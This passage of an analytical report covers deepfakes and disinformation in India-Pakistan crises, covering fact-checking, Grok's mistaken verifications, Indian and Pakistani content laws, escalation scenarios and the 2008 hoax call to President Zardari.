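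ISD suggests that the Chaudhry fake was also harder to recognise because he is less well known. X users everywhere know Trump's voice and manner, while few people outside Pakistan could have told that Chaudhry sounded wrong. Those who could were poorly placed to write a correction, because Pakistan had only just lifted its long ban on X, and the site requires contributors to have established accounts and to earn standing by rating other people's notes before they can write their own. The Trump fake also appeared on 1 May, six days before the fighting, when volunteers had less to check. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

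BOOM asked the Indian Air Force about the two jets but had received no answer by the time it published, and Alam searched for an Indian claim to have shot them down and found none. Because of this official silence, the fact-checkers couldn't tell readers whether Pakistan had lost two JF-17s, although they could prove that the video was forged.

India's long silence about its own losses left room for forgers to invent figures. Dawn published a Pakistani fact-check of a doctored video in which General Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, seemed to admit losing four Rafales. In August another fake showed the air force chief, A. P. Singh, conceding the loss of six jets and a Heron drone. Singh gave the genuine speech on a Saturday, and by Monday PIB Fact Check, the Indian government's fact-checking unit, had declared the altered version false, according to The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and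 a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025).

Fact-checkers also had too much to do. Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that he had checked about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May, the first day of the strikes. Jency Jacob, who runs BOOM's newsroom, said his staff decide how many people to put on a claim and publish what they have established without waiting for the full story. But he said, "We can't get it wrong, else we lose our credibility." The work also carried personal risk. According to CJR, an American journalism review, the fact-checker Mohammed Zubair said that hostile users had published his address and telephone number and that he had received death threats.

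### Asking Grok

Many users turned to Grok, the chatbot built into X, which answers in seconds when somebody tags it under a post. BOOM (2025) found that when one user did this under a copy of the Chaudhry clip, Grok replied, "There is no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated". Grok also mistook a video game dogfight for footage of Operation Sindoor, and old film of wildfires in Chile for an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot.

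Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* reports that Grok identified a video of Khartoum airport, which BOOM had debunked, as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase.

A wrong answer of this kind is worse than no answer because it reassures someone who had doubts. Rizvi said the chatbot's replies were often invented or out of date, "giving false credibility to disinformation". Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher, told BOOM that Grok's correct answers were incidental.

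Journalists chose these examples because Grok was wrong, so they don't show how often it erred. ISD noted a more cautious reply, accurate but not very helpful, in which Grok said that "both sides' conflicting narratives make the situation complex". In other cases it verified a claim only days after the first post. Chatbots have improved a great deal since May 2025, but they still depend on published reports, and few reliable ones exist in the first hours after a strike.

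### Three-hour deadlines

Indian authorities have set deadlines to shorten the lag. On 6 May 2024, with most of the voting in the general election still to come, the Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes and other fake content within three hours of learning about it. NewsMeter had debunked the doctored Amit Shah speech nine days earlier.

The instruction applied to parties, which were not the main source of the deceptive material. The cloned newsreaders and the invented telephone call that circulated before Delhi voted on 25 May appeared after the instruction and came from people who remain mostly unidentified. Parties could also disown pages run by their supporters. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often parties met the deadline, so there is no good evidence that the instruction worked.

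India's 2026 rules put the burden on platforms instead. The IT ministry issued them on 10 February, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove material when the authorities order it. An order can rest on any Indian law, including national security and public order laws, according to the German broadcaster DW, so the deadline covers genuine recordings as well as fakes. Platforms have two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation.

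According to the legal publisher Chambers, the rules also require the largest platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and clearly label synthetic uploads. Users must not be able to remove the label. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

These rules probably would not have shortened the time the Chaudhry clip stood uncorrected. The three-hour deadline starts only when the authorities issue an order, and during the fighting Indian officials mostly left alone false stories that flattered India. The person with the strongest grounds for an impersonation complaint was Chaudhry himself, a Pakistani general. A forger would not declare the clip synthetic, so catching it would have depended on the platform's own detection. A check of the images alone would probably have passed it, as the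 tool Alt News used did.

The rules are better suited to fakes that hurt India, because the government has a reason to act on them. Even for these fakes, there is little evidence that the rules work. The forged interview with the defence analyst Praful Bakshi circulated in November 2026, nine months after the ministry issued the rules, and a fact-checker exposed it. One case proves little, and nobody seems to have compared how long fakes stood uncorrected before and after February 2026.

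Other countries' experience gives no strong reason to expect the text of a law to achieve much. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, catalogued 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information from around the world. They found that enforcement can differ substantially from the written rules, and that results depend on whether institutions have the capacity to apply them.

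The main objection to the Indian rules is that they encourage censorship. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that free-speech advocates expect platforms to remove too much. The three-hour deadline leaves little time for a person to tell a deepfake from satire, so platforms may let software decide, and users have little chance to contest an order before their posts are removed. Much of India's synthetic campaign material was satire, and some of it mocked the government, which can now order such posts removed.

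Officials reply that 36 hours was too slow once a fake had gone viral. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament in August 2026 that labels and traceable metadata would let users recognise synthetic material and prevent deception, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The ministry also made some concessions in the final rules, which exempt routine good-faith editing, require authorities to give reasons for an order, and drop a draft requirement that a label fill 10 per cent of the picture.

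The reply addresses the complaint about speed better than the one about power. Prasada's labels would leave satire online, but a takedown order removes it, and the officials who issue the order may be its targets. Indian judges have already struck down a measure that gave officials a similar power, to decide what was true, according to Abbas and colleagues.

### Pakistan's cybercrime law and India's blocks

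Pakistan had a new law against false information before the crisis began. In January 2025, its legislators took less than fifteen minutes to pass an amendment to the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA). The amendment made spreading "false or fake information" an offence punishable by up to three years in prison, gave a new authority the power to block content, and allowed state institutions and the armed forces to count as victims of defamation.

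The government presented the law as an answer to fake news. Reporters Without Borders called it "a formidable legal weapon for blocking information", and Amnesty International objected to its vague wording. Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation examined how the authorities used it. They found that state-linked accounts circulated unverified claims of military victory in May 2025 without triggering the new provisions, while two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, were among those arrested for their posts. The foundation campaigns against the law, but its point about selective use is consistent with what is known. The most prominent official falsehood on the Pakistani side, the government's montage with the video game clip, stood for more than 20 hours before X users corrected it.

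The law could not reach the Indian accounts that spread the Chaudhry clip either. The most damaging wartime fakes tend to come from the opposing country, where a national law cannot punish the people responsible.

After the Pahalgam attack, India blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including that of the newspaper *Dawn*, accusing them of spreading false and provocative material about India. During the fighting it ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts for users in India. The accounts belonged to prominent Pakistanis and Pakistani news outlets, and to some people in Kashmir and elsewhere in India, including Anuradha Bhasin, the managing editor of the *Kashmir Times*. X complied but called the order censorship and encouraged those affected to go to court.

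Blocking does cut off some falsehoods, but it also cut Indians off from Pakistani denials. Soch Fact Check had checked whether Pakistani channels showed Chaudhry's supposed press conference. Indian viewers who tried to do the same would have found several of those channels missing. The block was incomplete, and BOOM, Alt News and NewsMeter, which knew where to look, all found the original footage on Pakistani pages.

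Indian officials also blocked a domestic news site, *The Wire*, for about a day, and later said they did so over an article reporting Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made Indian jet. CNN had published the story first, and its version remained available in India. *The Wire* called the order "unfair" but removed the article to get its site unblocked. India admitted three weeks later that it had lost jets.

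## How could a fake push two nuclear-armed states to escalate?

A fake becomes dangerous when it changes what a government or its troops do. Otherwise, it can go uncorrected for days without making war more likely. A fake could change their actions in five main ways: by giving leaders a false signal, giving troops a forged order, enraging the public, misleading the analysts who check warnings, or making people doubt a genuine message.

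The fake could come from a third party. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party provokes between two others. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that new technology gives states and non-state groups cheap ways to spread false information during a crisis. In South Asia, a militant group that wanted India and Pakistan to fight would have a motive to release such a fake.

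### A false signal reaches a leader

Suppose an Indian minister receives a fake recording in which a Pakistani general orders a missile strike for that night. The minister believes it and tells the prime minister. A missile could arrive within minutes of launch, so waiting for proof looks dangerous, and India strikes the launchers first. Pakistan, which had ordered nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates. This would be inadvertent escalation, because India strikes deliberately but misjudges how Pakistan will understand the strike.

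A fake can push two nuclear-armed states to escalate only if it gets past the officials who would normally check it and a leader thinks that waiting is riskier than acting. Escalation is more likely if the fake concerns something that sensors can't observe. A forged conversation is harder to refute than forged footage of an explosion, for example, because radar can show whether a missile is in the air but not whether a general has decided to launch one.

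Impostors have reached senior officials directly. In 2025, someone used AI to impersonate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers. In 2008, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president without using AI. Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* cites voice cloning against senior officials as a reason for countries to cooperate on AI rules.

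### A forged order reaches troops

A fake order could reach a unit in the field by telephone, radio or messaging app, in the voice of a commander the officers know. If jamming or overloaded lines stopped them from confirming it, they might obey and fire on an enemy post, and the enemy might fire back. The escalation would be accidental, since nobody with the authority to order the attack had intended it. A forged order to retreat could also lead to fighting if the enemy occupied the empty position and the first army tried to take it back.

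A forged order can trigger an attack only if the unit receiving it cannot check it and already holds weapons it can use without further permission. Armies authenticate orders with codes, call-backs and known channels, and are strictest about nuclear weapons. A forged order is therefore more likely to work on an infantry company or a drone team than on a nuclear missile regiment.

Fake orders from leaders have mostly been public broadcasts. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Zelensky denied it the same day, and the army kept fighting. The claim that somebody cloned the Indian army chief's voice to order a retreat in May 2025 remains uncorroborated.

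### Public anger closes off a way down

A fake can affect a government's decision even if no leader believes it. Suppose a synthetic video shows soldiers torturing a captured pilot. It spreads on phones and then on television, and opposition politicians demand revenge. The government suspects the video is false, but fears that saying so will look like an excuse for weakness. It orders another strike, or rejects a ceasefire it would otherwise have accepted. This is deliberate escalation, because the government knowingly crosses a threshold to protect its political standing at home.

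Geipel (2025), in *The Post-Truth Information Environment, Artificial Intelligence, and International Security*, expects governments, activists and armed groups to use AI routinely for "rage farming", or inflaming a chosen audience through its media feeds. He thinks this will start some conflicts and prolong others, and that later corrections rarely undo all the damage. These are scenarios, and he does not measure how often they occur.

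Public anger over a fake matters most when the government fears its own voters more than another round of fighting, and when the fake is corrected only after leaders have decided how to respond. It also matters whether officials will correct falsehoods that suit them. In May 2025, Indian officials mostly did not correct false reports of Indian victories. A government could also knowingly use a fake as a pretext for an attack it already wanted to make.

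### Fakes contaminate the evidence

Officials who receive a warning compare it with other information. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that US officials trying to verify a nuclear attack might check satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, and accounts from the ground in social media and foreign news.

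A forger could supply a video of missile launchers leaving a base, a doctored satellite picture of their empty garages, and accounts from several invented residents describing a convoy. If analysts treat these as separate confirmations, they will report the movement with confidence, and their leaders might put their own forces on higher alert. The other side would detect this real alert and raise its own. Each government would then have genuine evidence that the other is preparing for war, though neither intended to escalate.

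The error is counting one source several times. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the launchers are moving, and each report is four times as likely to appear if they are moving as if they aren't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to about 57 per cent. If one person made all three, together they multiply the odds by at most four, which raises the probability to no more than about 8 per cent.

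A fake could push two nuclear-armed states to escalate only if a country had a gap in its own surveillance and too little time to trace where the material came from. Dumbacher wants intelligence agencies to record the origin of AI-derived information more carefully, and cites the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which labels its machine-generated intelligence. But such labels cover only the agency's own products. Fakes can also do harm even if analysts believe none of them, because sorting through them delays the discovery of a genuine warning.

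### Doubt about a genuine message

After several days of forged admissions and apologies, a government might make a real offer to stop fighting, perhaps in a recorded statement. The other side suspects a trick, or a faction that opposes a ceasefire says the recording is AI-generated. A planned strike goes ahead while officials check. The first government concludes that the enemy has refused its offer and retaliates with more force. This escalation is inadvertent. If a faction gets its way by calling a genuine recording fake, its gain is an example of the liar's dividend.

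The danger is greatest when the offer arrives outside an authenticated channel and the recipient has already scheduled an attack. The DGMO hotline should help, but only if it works and officers use it, and they have sometimes avoided it for fear of deception. On 10 May 2025, a day when both countries had already fired missiles, Pakistan's DGMO could not reach his Indian counterpart at first, and hours passed before they spoke.

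Doubt can also prevent an attack. Krewson (2025) argues in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* that doubt about the chemical attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 stalled the response, and Washington backed away from strikes on Syria. The British parliament's vote against taking part and Russia's offer to help remove Syria's chemical weapons also contributed. The case shows that the effect of doubt depends on what people doubt. They are likely to delay an attack if they doubt the grounds for it, but they prolong the fighting if they doubt an offer to stop.

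### The case for alarm

Dumbacher's argument depends mainly on speed. American and Russian forces are ready to launch on warning, meaning as soon as they detect incoming missiles, which leaves a leader minutes to judge whether the attack is real. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. A fake would therefore need to deceive the president for only a few minutes.

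She also argues that the usual filters no longer protect leaders from deepfakes. President Trump sees them on his phone and sometimes reposts them, as do many of his close advisers. She thinks policymakers may trust "what their own eyes and devices tell them" over an intelligence assessment. A leader influenced by deepfakes might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an American ally.

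Dumbacher also warns that AI software interpreting early-warning data could report an attack that isn't happening, even if nobody has faked anything. A Soviet warning system did this in 1983, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Dumbacher doubts that people working with AI would be so sceptical, citing research that those with average experience of it tend to defer to its output. Engineers also couldn't train such software on real nuclear attacks, because there have been none since 1945. Keeping AI out of early warning would reduce this risk but would do nothing about a deepfake on a president's phone. For that, she proposes giving intelligence officers time to validate information before a leader acts on it, and improving crisis hotlines.

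Herbert Lin of Stanford University makes a broader argument in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published the article, his three hypothetical scenarios show AI shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence, and disrupting the signals nuclear powers use to indicate their intentions. Lin writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". Because the scenarios are hypothetical, they can show that these effects are possible but not that they are common.

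Both writers focus mainly on the largest nuclear powers, and their arguments apply only partly to India and Pakistan. India's no-first-use promise is hard to reconcile with launching on an unconfirmed warning. In both countries, a command authority rather than one person formally decides whether to launch. However, Indian and Pakistani leaders would have only minutes of warning, compared with up to half an hour for a strike by an American intercontinental missile.

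The number of fakes may matter more than the quality of any one. If each fake in a crisis had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a military response, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 200 fakes would succeed is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and the chances would not really be independent, because leaders who have seen several fakes exposed will probably be more careful with the next. But small risks can still add up across many fakes, which is why a long list of failed ones does little to reassure those who are worried.

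### The case for doubt

A leader in a crisis has radar, satellites, embassies and intelligence officers as well as a phone, and a fake has to be more convincing than all of them. Biometric Update's *Deepfake protocols for world leaders needed now* reports that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, regards deepfakes as fundamentally no different from earlier wartime deception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar point in its title. *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, counts disinformation among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, but adds that some uses of AI could be stabilising.

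Governments sometimes ignore fakes that reach huge audiences. In November 2024, a voice resembling Trump's seemed to threaten Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, with arrest. The clip drew millions of views, but according to the NATO Association of Canada, governments did not treat it as a diplomatic threat. However, the United States and Canada were allies and had good reason to assume the clip was a joke. India would take a similar clip of a Pakistani general threatening an Indian minister more seriously.

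A better test came in October 2022, when Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarises, argues that the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia. But the United States, Britain and France rejected the allegation within a day, and international inspectors then found nothing to support it. Russia's defence minister had made the claim himself in phone calls to his foreign counterparts, so direct lines can confirm who is speaking without preventing the speaker from lying.

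Mutual distrust gives India and Pakistan some protection against fakes, since neither government believes much of what comes from the other. But it protects them less against fake threats than against fake concessions. An Indian officer who hears a Pakistani general offer peace may suspect a trick, while a forged threat from the same general would confirm what the officer already expects. The same distrust also makes each side more likely to dismiss a real concession.

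False claims of victory can also help a government stop escalating. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian state television said that 80 Americans had died. None had, but the claim probably made it easier for Iran to stop there. In May 2025 an Indian who believed that Karachi port was in ashes, or a Pakistani who believed that missiles had wrecked 15 Indian airbases, could accept a ceasefire as a victory. Synthetic pictures of victory may have had the same effect. But a public convinced that it won easily may want its government to go further next time, and so may officials who believe their own side's claims.

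### What happens when planners or the public see a deepfake

In *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, Kyra Rauschenbach describes a late-2025 exercise with experienced NATO war planners. She runs the public-sector business of Reality Defender, an American company that sells protection against deepfakes. The planners received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, along with "bad AI", which consisted of hostile analytic tools and deepfakes that Reality Defender had made. According to Rauschenbach, participants repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video, and ordered military action against a fictional region because of it.

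She calls the result unequivocal, but doesn't say how many people took part and mentions no comparison group that saw the same reports without the video. Without one, nobody can tell whether the planners would have ordered action anyway. People in a military exercise expect something to happen and may assume the organisers included a news video to move the story along. Officers on real duty, however, know that ignoring the video might be the right choice.

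NATO's own accounts do not confirm the result. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) describes an experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", held at an event in Portugal in September 2025. Three companies, from France, Britain and the United States, worked with eight experts to examine how AI influences operators and commanders. This is probably the same line of work, but the account does not name the companies, mention deepfakes or give any findings.

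The series ended with an event in Istanbul from 13 to 17 October. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) covers quantum-safe communication, drones and sea mines but does not mention deepfakes. Neither does *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025), from NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, relies on Reality Defender's account, so it adds no independent evidence. The exercise may well have gone as Rauschenbach says, but the published evidence supports only the conclusion that some planners, on one occasion, acted on a fake despite having better information.

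A game played once or twice is a poor way to measure how often people make a mistake. War on the Rocks argues that such games are useful for showing how and why players make their decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards essential. Here it would help to know whether the planners thought the video was genuine, thought it outweighed the reports, or never read the reports properly. Each problem would need a different remedy, and detection software would clearly be needed only for the first.

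Better study designs exist. The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University describes two large simulations in which Christopher Whyte compared the decisions military and policy professionals made with no AI, with AI as an adviser, and with AI authorised to act alone. He was studying unfamiliar AI systems, but the same design would suit deepfakes, with some planners seeing a fake, others a genuine report, and a third group neither. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, in a workshop on human and machine bias.

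The closest large test concerns cyberattacks. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used a war game with 580 players to study whether uncertainty about new technology leads to nuclear use or restraint. Players who feared their nuclear systems were vulnerable did not rush to fire first. Players who were confident they could disable the enemy's systems planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. If deepfakes work in a similar way, a leader who is wrongly certain may be more dangerous than one who is unsure what to believe.

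*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines public reactions to two posts on X from Sudan's civil war, using the best-liked replies to each. The first post carried a cloned voice of the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, apparently discussing an attack on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent trust. But the distrust covered the whole post, including its caption, and few sceptics recognised the forgery. Suspicion of the person who posted it made up 37 per cent of the reasons Mohamed recorded, while the use of AI made up only 10 per cent. Some people believed the recording and defended what the general seemed to say.

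The second post tested the liar's dividend. In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, said that an embarrassing leaked recording was an AI fake, although investigators found it genuine. Only two of 105 replies accepted his excuse. More than a third of the reasons given for rejecting it were that AI could not yet produce a conversation with such local jargon and overlapping voices, an argument that would be weaker now.

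Well-liked replies are not a representative sample, and people may not privately believe what they post. Still, the study suggests that people judge a recording mainly by its source and by whose side it helps. Indians and Pakistanis would therefore be quick to reject a fake from the other country and slower to question one from their own. Institutions can make the same mistake. Sudan's national television, for example, shared a satirical AI recording of the rival commander that others were already passing off as genuine.

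Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with Indian or Pakistani officers.

### Four questions to ask about any case

To show that a fake caused a government to escalate, the evidence has to answer four questions.

1. Did the fake reach a decision-maker, meaning someone with the power to order or halt military action? View counts can't settle this, but testimony or official records can.
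2. Did that person believe it? Quoting a fake in public is weak evidence, since officials sometimes repeat claims they doubt.
3. Was it still uncorrected, as far as that person knew, at the moment of decision? A fact-check that nobody had shown them would not count as a correction.
4. Did the decision differ because of the fake? A leader may believe a fake and still do exactly what they had already planned.

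If any answer is no, the fake did not cause the escalation, and if an answer is unknown, the case is unproven. The test changes slightly for two of the routes. When public anger drives the decision, the second and third questions apply to the public, and it is enough that the leader acted because of the public's reaction. When the problem is doubt, the item is genuine and the leader mistakes it for a fake.

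The NATO exercise is incomplete by this test. The video reached people who gave the orders in the game, and they seem to have believed it. They had reports that contradicted it, but Rauschenbach does not mention anyone telling them it was fake. The fourth question cannot be answered without a comparison group.

Real crises have no comparison group, so investigators have to use timing to judge whether a fake caused an escalation. If a government ordered a strike before the fake first appeared, the fake can't have caused it. If a government stood its forces down within hours of learning that a message was forged, and nothing else had changed, the message probably explains why they were on alert.

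## Did forged messages move South Asian governments before generative AI?

Late on Friday 28 November 2008, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. Gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, had been killing people in Mumbai for two days. The caller threatened that India would attack unless Pakistan acted at once against those responsible. Mukherjee had not made the call, but Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert.

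### The call to Zardari

Dawn broke the story a week later. Normally the president's staff would have written down the caller's number and message, consulted the foreign ministry and the high commission (the equivalent of an embassy), and called back on that number. Because tension was high, some senior staff skipped these steps and put the call straight through. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory remarks.

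Many in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war. Advisers told the prime minister to hurry back from Lahore. On Saturday morning, fighter jets with live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. Security officials told reporters that the next 24 to 48 hours were critical and that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. One senior official denied that anybody had panicked but said "it was not possible to take any chances". A diplomat who knew about the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true.

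Pakistani officials also called Washington. *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012), based on interviews with American officials, describes the fear in Washington that Pakistan might strike to pre-empt an Indian attack. Zardari had been president for less than three months, and one member of the White House's national security staff recalled worrying about "an inexperienced government with nukes!"

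Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, had her staff ring Mukherjee, but at first they couldn't reach him. She began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When they finally spoke, he denied having threatened Zardari and pointed out that he would hardly be in his home state if his government were about to attack. The tension had eased by late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the call to Zardari.

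Someone claiming to be Mukherjee had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped the call. Nayak and Krepon report that the same person had tried to reach President George W. Bush through the White House switchboard and failed. Much the same deception worked on the office that had waived its checks.

### What remains in dispute

Pakistan insisted that the call to Zardari had come from India. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, as saying it came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry. According to CBS News, Pakistani officials also suggested that a prankster inside the ministry had used Mukherjee's telephone. Indian officials told the Americans that no one had called from the ministry's numbers, and hinted that the caller had manipulated the caller ID.

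In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee said he had learned of the supposed call from "friends from third countries". He found it worrying that a neighbouring state might consider acting on a hoax, and accused people in Pakistan of using the story to distract from the origins of the Mumbai attack.

Indian officials had added to the confusion. On 1 December an official at India's foreign ministry told American diplomats that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and the official corrected her account on 3 December. The US ambassador, David Mulford, then told Washington in a cable, available in Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks*, that the call had not taken place. He suspected that the official had been misled by talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called.

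Mukherjee did speak to a Pakistani leader that evening. He rang the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, who was visiting Delhi, and accounts of their conversation differ widely:

- According to Dawn, Mukherjee told Rice that the conversation had been cordial, and Qureshi confirmed it.
- The Indian official told Mulford's staff that Mukherjee had read out prepared points and made no threats.
- Mukherjee wrote in his own memoir, according to Pakistan Today's *Mumbai attacks*, that he told Qureshi to leave India.
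- Rice wrote in her memoir that Mukherjee admitted to having told Qureshi that Pakistan was leaving India "no choice but to go to war". NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* quotes the passage, in which Mukherjee says that Qureshi had taken his words the wrong way.

If Rice remembered correctly, the alarm in Islamabad could have come partly from a genuine call. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zardari said that the caller had spoken to him, and Indian and American officials were already discussing hoax calls to the State Department on 29 November. A harsh real call and a fake one on the same evening would have reinforced each other. The real call may also explain why Pakistan sent its air force chief's plane to fetch Qureshi early on Saturday, which Dawn attributed to the hoax. If Mukherjee had just told Qureshi to leave, Pakistan needed no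 other reason to collect him.

The caller's identity is uncertain too. A year later, in Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, unnamed investigators said he was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Hyderabad, Pakistan, for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card. By this account, he first posed as Zardari and rang Mukherjee's office, where an operator began checking the call and promised that the minister would ring back. He then posed as Mukherjee and rang Zardari and the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani. The investigators said the Delhi number on Zardari's records came from India's attempt to check the first call.

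The story accounts for most of the known facts, including the Indian number. Pakistani agents reportedly raided the jail the next morning and found more than a dozen SIM cards. Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, accepts the story in *Pakistan foreign minister was in Delhi on 26/11*. The Pakistani journalist Nadir Hassan, who at first thought it absurd, came to accept it in *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, partly because neither Zardari nor the army would gain from leaking something so embarrassing.

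However, the army's spokesman told Dawn he thought the report couldn't be true. Dawn's investigators also said they had reached their conclusions within hours, yet Rehman was still blaming the Indian ministry a week later. Either nobody had told her or the investigators were less certain than they later claimed. Some journalists did not treat the call as a hoax even then. The Diplomat's *WikiLeaks on 26/11 Attack* (2010) reported that Mukherjee had "apparently" threatened Zardari.

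### Did the call cause the alert?

The hoax call meets the first three of the four tests for whether a fake changed a decision: it reached President Zardari, he believed it, and nobody had exposed it when the jets took off. His belief is unusually well documented. Karan Thapar, an Indian television journalist, recalled in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011) that Zardari rang him on the Saturday afternoon and asked him to advise India's foreign minister "not to ring and threaten people". On the Sunday, India's high commissioner in Islamabad asked Thapar to assure Zardari that the call was a fake. Zardari chuckled, said it was not a hoax, and told Thapar to forget about it.

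The fourth test, whether Pakistan would have acted differently without the call, is harder. Dawn's sources linked the alert directly to the call, and the timing fits. But Pakistan had other reasons to fear an attack. According to Bisaria, India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, suggested firing a cruise missile at Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters at a meeting after the Mumbai attacks. Pakistan's air force might have gone on alert anyway as a precaution. The siege in Mumbai ended on the Saturday, which would have helped to calm people. The call probably brought the alert forward or raised its level, but nobody can show that Pakistan would have done nothing without it.

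Tension eased while Zardari still believed the call was real, or at least said he did. Pakistan's leaders could be reassured without knowing who had called, because Washington could ask Delhi whether India was about to attack and pass on the answer. India's own denials helped less because Pakistan's leaders distrusted them. India also did nothing to confirm their fears. Menon told Mulford on 29 November that "no one is mobilising", according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*.

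The fake call also took up American officials' attention. One former White House official told Nayak and Krepon that it "changed everything" and risked letting the crisis spin out of control. The Hindu reports that Rice, still nervous, cut short a European trip and flew to the region on 3 December. She may well have gone anyway, since sending senior officials was a familiar part of American crisis plans for South Asia. Most of the American officials in Nayak and Krepon's study thought the Mumbai crisis was less dangerous than those of 1999 and 2001–2002, so the call raised the risk of war from a fairly low level.

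### A nuclear reminder on Twitter

In December 2016 the website AWD News published an invented story claiming that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who was no longer defence minister, and according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), its first paragraph contradicted its headline.

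Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied as if he believed the report. On 23 December he wrote on Twitter that Israel's minister was threatening nuclear retaliation and that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Geo News (2016) reported that major international outlets had covered the tweet by 25 December. Israel's defence ministry said that Ya'alon had never made the statement and that the reports were "entirely false". NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* records that Asif deleted the tweet.

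The website was probably part of a foreign influence campaign. The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel* (2018) reports that Lee Foster, an analyst at the cybersecurity company FireEye, linked AWD News to an Iranian operation that the company had uncovered on Facebook. Foster's finding concerns who ran the site and does not show that anyone in Iran wrote the story to get a response from a Pakistani minister.

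The fake reached a senior official, who seems to have believed it and had seen no correction. Without it, he would have had no reason to write the tweet. But Asif only tweeted. There is no report that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces, and the army has more say over such decisions than the defence minister does. The two countries were not in a crisis, they are thousands of kilometres apart, and Israel replied with a correction instead of a counter-threat. NTI warns that a similar mistake during a diplomatic crisis could be much more dangerous.

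### Balakot, February 2019

The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan is a useful baseline because social media was widespread in both countries by then, but convincing synthetic video was not. On 26 February India bombed what it called a militant camp near Balakot, in Pakistan, in retaliation for the Pulwama bombing. Pakistan struck back by air the next day, and on 1 March it returned the Indian pilot it had shot down.

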